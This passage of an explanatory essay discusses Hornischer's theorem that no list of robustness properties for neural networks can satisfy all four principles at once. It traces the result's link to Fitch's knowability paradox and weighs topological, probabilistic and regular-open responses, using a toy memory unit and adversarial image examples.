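For the memory unit, let φ be "the state settles at 1", on the topological reading. Then s is 0.5, and ψ holds at every state except 0.5. Countermodels requires a state at which ψ is stably false. The only candidate is 0.5, but ψ holds at the states on both sides of it, so ψ is not stably false there.

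Lines 3 to 5 contain the main idea. If an attacker could robustly trick a network at s′, no image similar to s′ could already produce "speed limit", but one of them would have to produce it for the trick to work. The same contradiction follows even if we let a state be a pair of a network and an image, so that a different network may supply the countermodel.

### The link to Fitch's paradox

The proof adapts Frederic Fitch's 1963 argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Fitch credited the argument to an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church.

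Suppose the number of books in a library is even and nobody knows this. Then the statement "the number is even, and nobody knows that it is" is true. If every truth can be known, someone could know this one. That person would know both that the number is even and that nobody knows it is. But only truths can be known, so nobody would know that the number is even, which is a contradiction. So if every truth can be known, the library cannot have such an unknown truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* reports that philosophers rediscovered the argument in the 1970s and took it to refute verificationism, the view that all meaningful statements, and so all truths, are verifiable.

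Moore-closure is named after Moore sentences, which have the form "p, but I don't know that p". Fitch's argument uses only two facts about knowledge: whatever we know is true, and if we know "p and q", we know p and we know q. So, as *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) notes, it works for any operator with these two features. Hornischer replaces "someone knows" with "robustly" and "possibly" with "at some state". The principle that every truth can be known then becomes Countermodels, restricted to statements that a behaviour on the list is absent.

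□φ could also mean that we can explain why a network shows behaviour φ, with T containing every behaviour that we can explain whenever it occurs. Robustness then holds by definition, and Factivity requires explanations to be correct. Moore-closure follows if, whenever we can explain something, we can also explain why we can explain it. Countermodels must fail unless we can always explain either a behaviour or its absence. If it fails, some behaviour in T is absent on some inputs, but we can't explain its absence on any input.

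### What would we have to give up?

The answer depends on what "similar" means. Hornischer shows that if it means within a fixed distance ε, and T contains every behaviour that satisfies Robustness, then all four principles hold. Every behaviour in T is therefore trivial in the theorem's sense.

When the inputs form one connected region, Robustness alone rules out any property that holds for some inputs but not others. Suppose "the state settles at 1" were robust with ε = 0.01 at every state where it holds. It holds at 1, so it would also hold at 0.995, then at 0.99, and after 200 such steps at 0, where it is false. The same argument applies to images if we can continuously change any realistic image into any other while keeping every intermediate image realistic.

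But a behaviour that is trivial in this sense may still be useful. Suppose the memory unit starts only in [0, 0.4] or [0.6, 1], and ε is 0.1. The chain can't cross the gap, so "the state settles at 1" satisfies all four principles. This property is constant on each interval but distinguishes the two. The clopen properties in Hornischer's logic of triples satisfy the principles for a similar reason on the topological reading, since a clopen set has no boundary. Hornischer accepts that triviality is harmless when the classes are well separated, but many tasks have inputs that are close to members of both classes.

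One response is to give up Robustness for borderline inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold δ. Confidence here is the gap between the highest score and the next. The paper describes a search for the smallest δ for which the requirement holds.

For the memory unit, distance from 0.5 can serve as a measure of confidence. We can require that every state less than 0.1 away from a state at or above 0.6 settles at 1. The unit meets this requirement, which blocks the chain. The requirement covers 0.55 because it is close to 0.6, but 0.55 is itself below the threshold, so being close to 0.55 doesn't require a state to settle at 1. In practice, someone has to decide what the system should do when confidence is low, such as slowing the car down.

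On the topological reading, if T contains every property that is stable wherever it holds, then Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure all hold but Countermodels fails. The unit's ψ is an example, since it holds everywhere except at 0.5. Giving up Countermodels means accepting that some items on the list fail only in borderline cases.

However, this reading makes robustness too easy to achieve. Suppose a network computes a continuous score for "stop sign" and outputs "yes" when the score is above 0.9. If an image scores above 0.9, so do all images whose pixel values are close enough to it. Every such classifier counts as robust in its "yes" answers, even if it was trained badly. The safe distance may be smaller than the computer's rounding error. Hornischer suggests replacing the usual notion of closeness between pixel values with one that reflects what people see as similar, but there is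 no agreed definition of that kind of similarity.

Boundary cases matter even though the boundary itself typically has volume zero, because an attacker needs only an image near it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports evidence from several architectures and datasets that boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces.

We could also give up Factivity by using probabilities. We draw similar images at random, with closer ones more likely, and say that □φ holds if the probability of φ is above some threshold, such as 0.7. An image can then count as robustly "speed limit" even if the network outputs something else on that image. This definition also suits language models that generate words at random. We might say that a model robustly mentions Paris in answer to a prompt if it does so with probability above 0.7.

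Giving up Factivity is not enough to avoid the theorem. Line 5 needs only the weaker assumption that if most similar images do not robustly lack φ, then the image itself does not robustly lack φ. Hornischer argues that this assumption is plausible and shows that the theorem still applies when the threshold is at least ½.

Another principle must therefore fail if the behaviour is not trivial. Hornischer gives an example with two states, a and b, in which Countermodels fails. A random draw gives a with probability 3/4 starting from a and 1/2 starting from b. The threshold is 2/3, and T contains only the property "the state is a". This property holds robustly at a. It is absent at b, but "not a" has probability only 1/2 there, so the property is not robustly absent at either state.

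Hornischer considers the probabilistic reading a promising compromise because it allows decision boundaries without making every classifier robust. It suits random disturbances, such as changes in lighting, better than it suits attackers, who choose their images.

### Is Moore-closure a fair demand?

Hornischer defends Moore-closure by arguing that trusting a network's output "2" requires some assurance that nobody can easily trick the network into giving that output. The same assurance is a reason to trust the statement that nobody can easily do so. If T contains everything that is stable wherever it holds, Moore-closure also follows formally on both the Kripke and the topological reading, so we don't have to assume it separately.

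The argument is weakest where it combines Moore-closure with Countermodels. We should expect a clear case in which a network does not output "speed limit", such as a black image. But Moore-closure adds "nobody can trick the network into 'speed limit'" to the statements Countermodels applies to, so Countermodels also requires a clear case in which that statement fails. It fails only in borderline cases, and the proof shows that no case can be robustly borderline. It is reasonable to ask for clear counterexamples to a label and to ask whether an attacker can produce that label, but much less reasonable to expect clear counterexamples to every statement about attacks.

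We can avoid the conflict by restricting the list T to regular open properties. A set is regular open if adding its boundary points and then taking the interior returns the original set. "The state settles at 1" is regular open, because adding the boundary point 0.5 to the states above 0.5 gives [0.5, 1], whose interior within [0, 1] is again the states above 0.5. The unit's ψ contains every state except 0.5. It is not regular open, because adding 0.5 gives the whole interval, whose interior is still the whole interval. Hornischer notes that if T contains only regular open properties, Countermodels holds and Moore-closure fails. Factivity and Robustness still hold on the topological reading, so the list can include labels with decision boundaries. Whether an attacker can trick the network is a separate question with its own standard of evidence.

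Philosophers have proposed similar restrictions for Fitch's paradox. Michael Dummett limits the claim that truths are knowable to statements of a certain logical form. Dorothy Edgington instead proposed that if something is actually true, someone, possibly in a different situation, could know that it is actually true. For a classifier, the counterpart would be a statement about one fixed image, such as "image 17 lies on a decision boundary". Its truth doesn't change when the input changes, so it can hold stably, unlike "the current image lies on a decision boundary". Others change the underlying logic. Hornischer leaves open whether any of these solutions gives a satisfactory definition of robustness.

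The theorem limits what we can require of a whole list of behaviours at every input, but it doesn't prevent us from proving individual robustness claims. For example, every state within 0.1 of 0.8 lies above 0.5, so the memory unit settles at 1 from all of them. Certified bounds for an image classifier likewise prove that □φ holds at a particular image for a particular ε. A specification can require this for any number of images, as long as it doesn't require different labels for images that are too close together.
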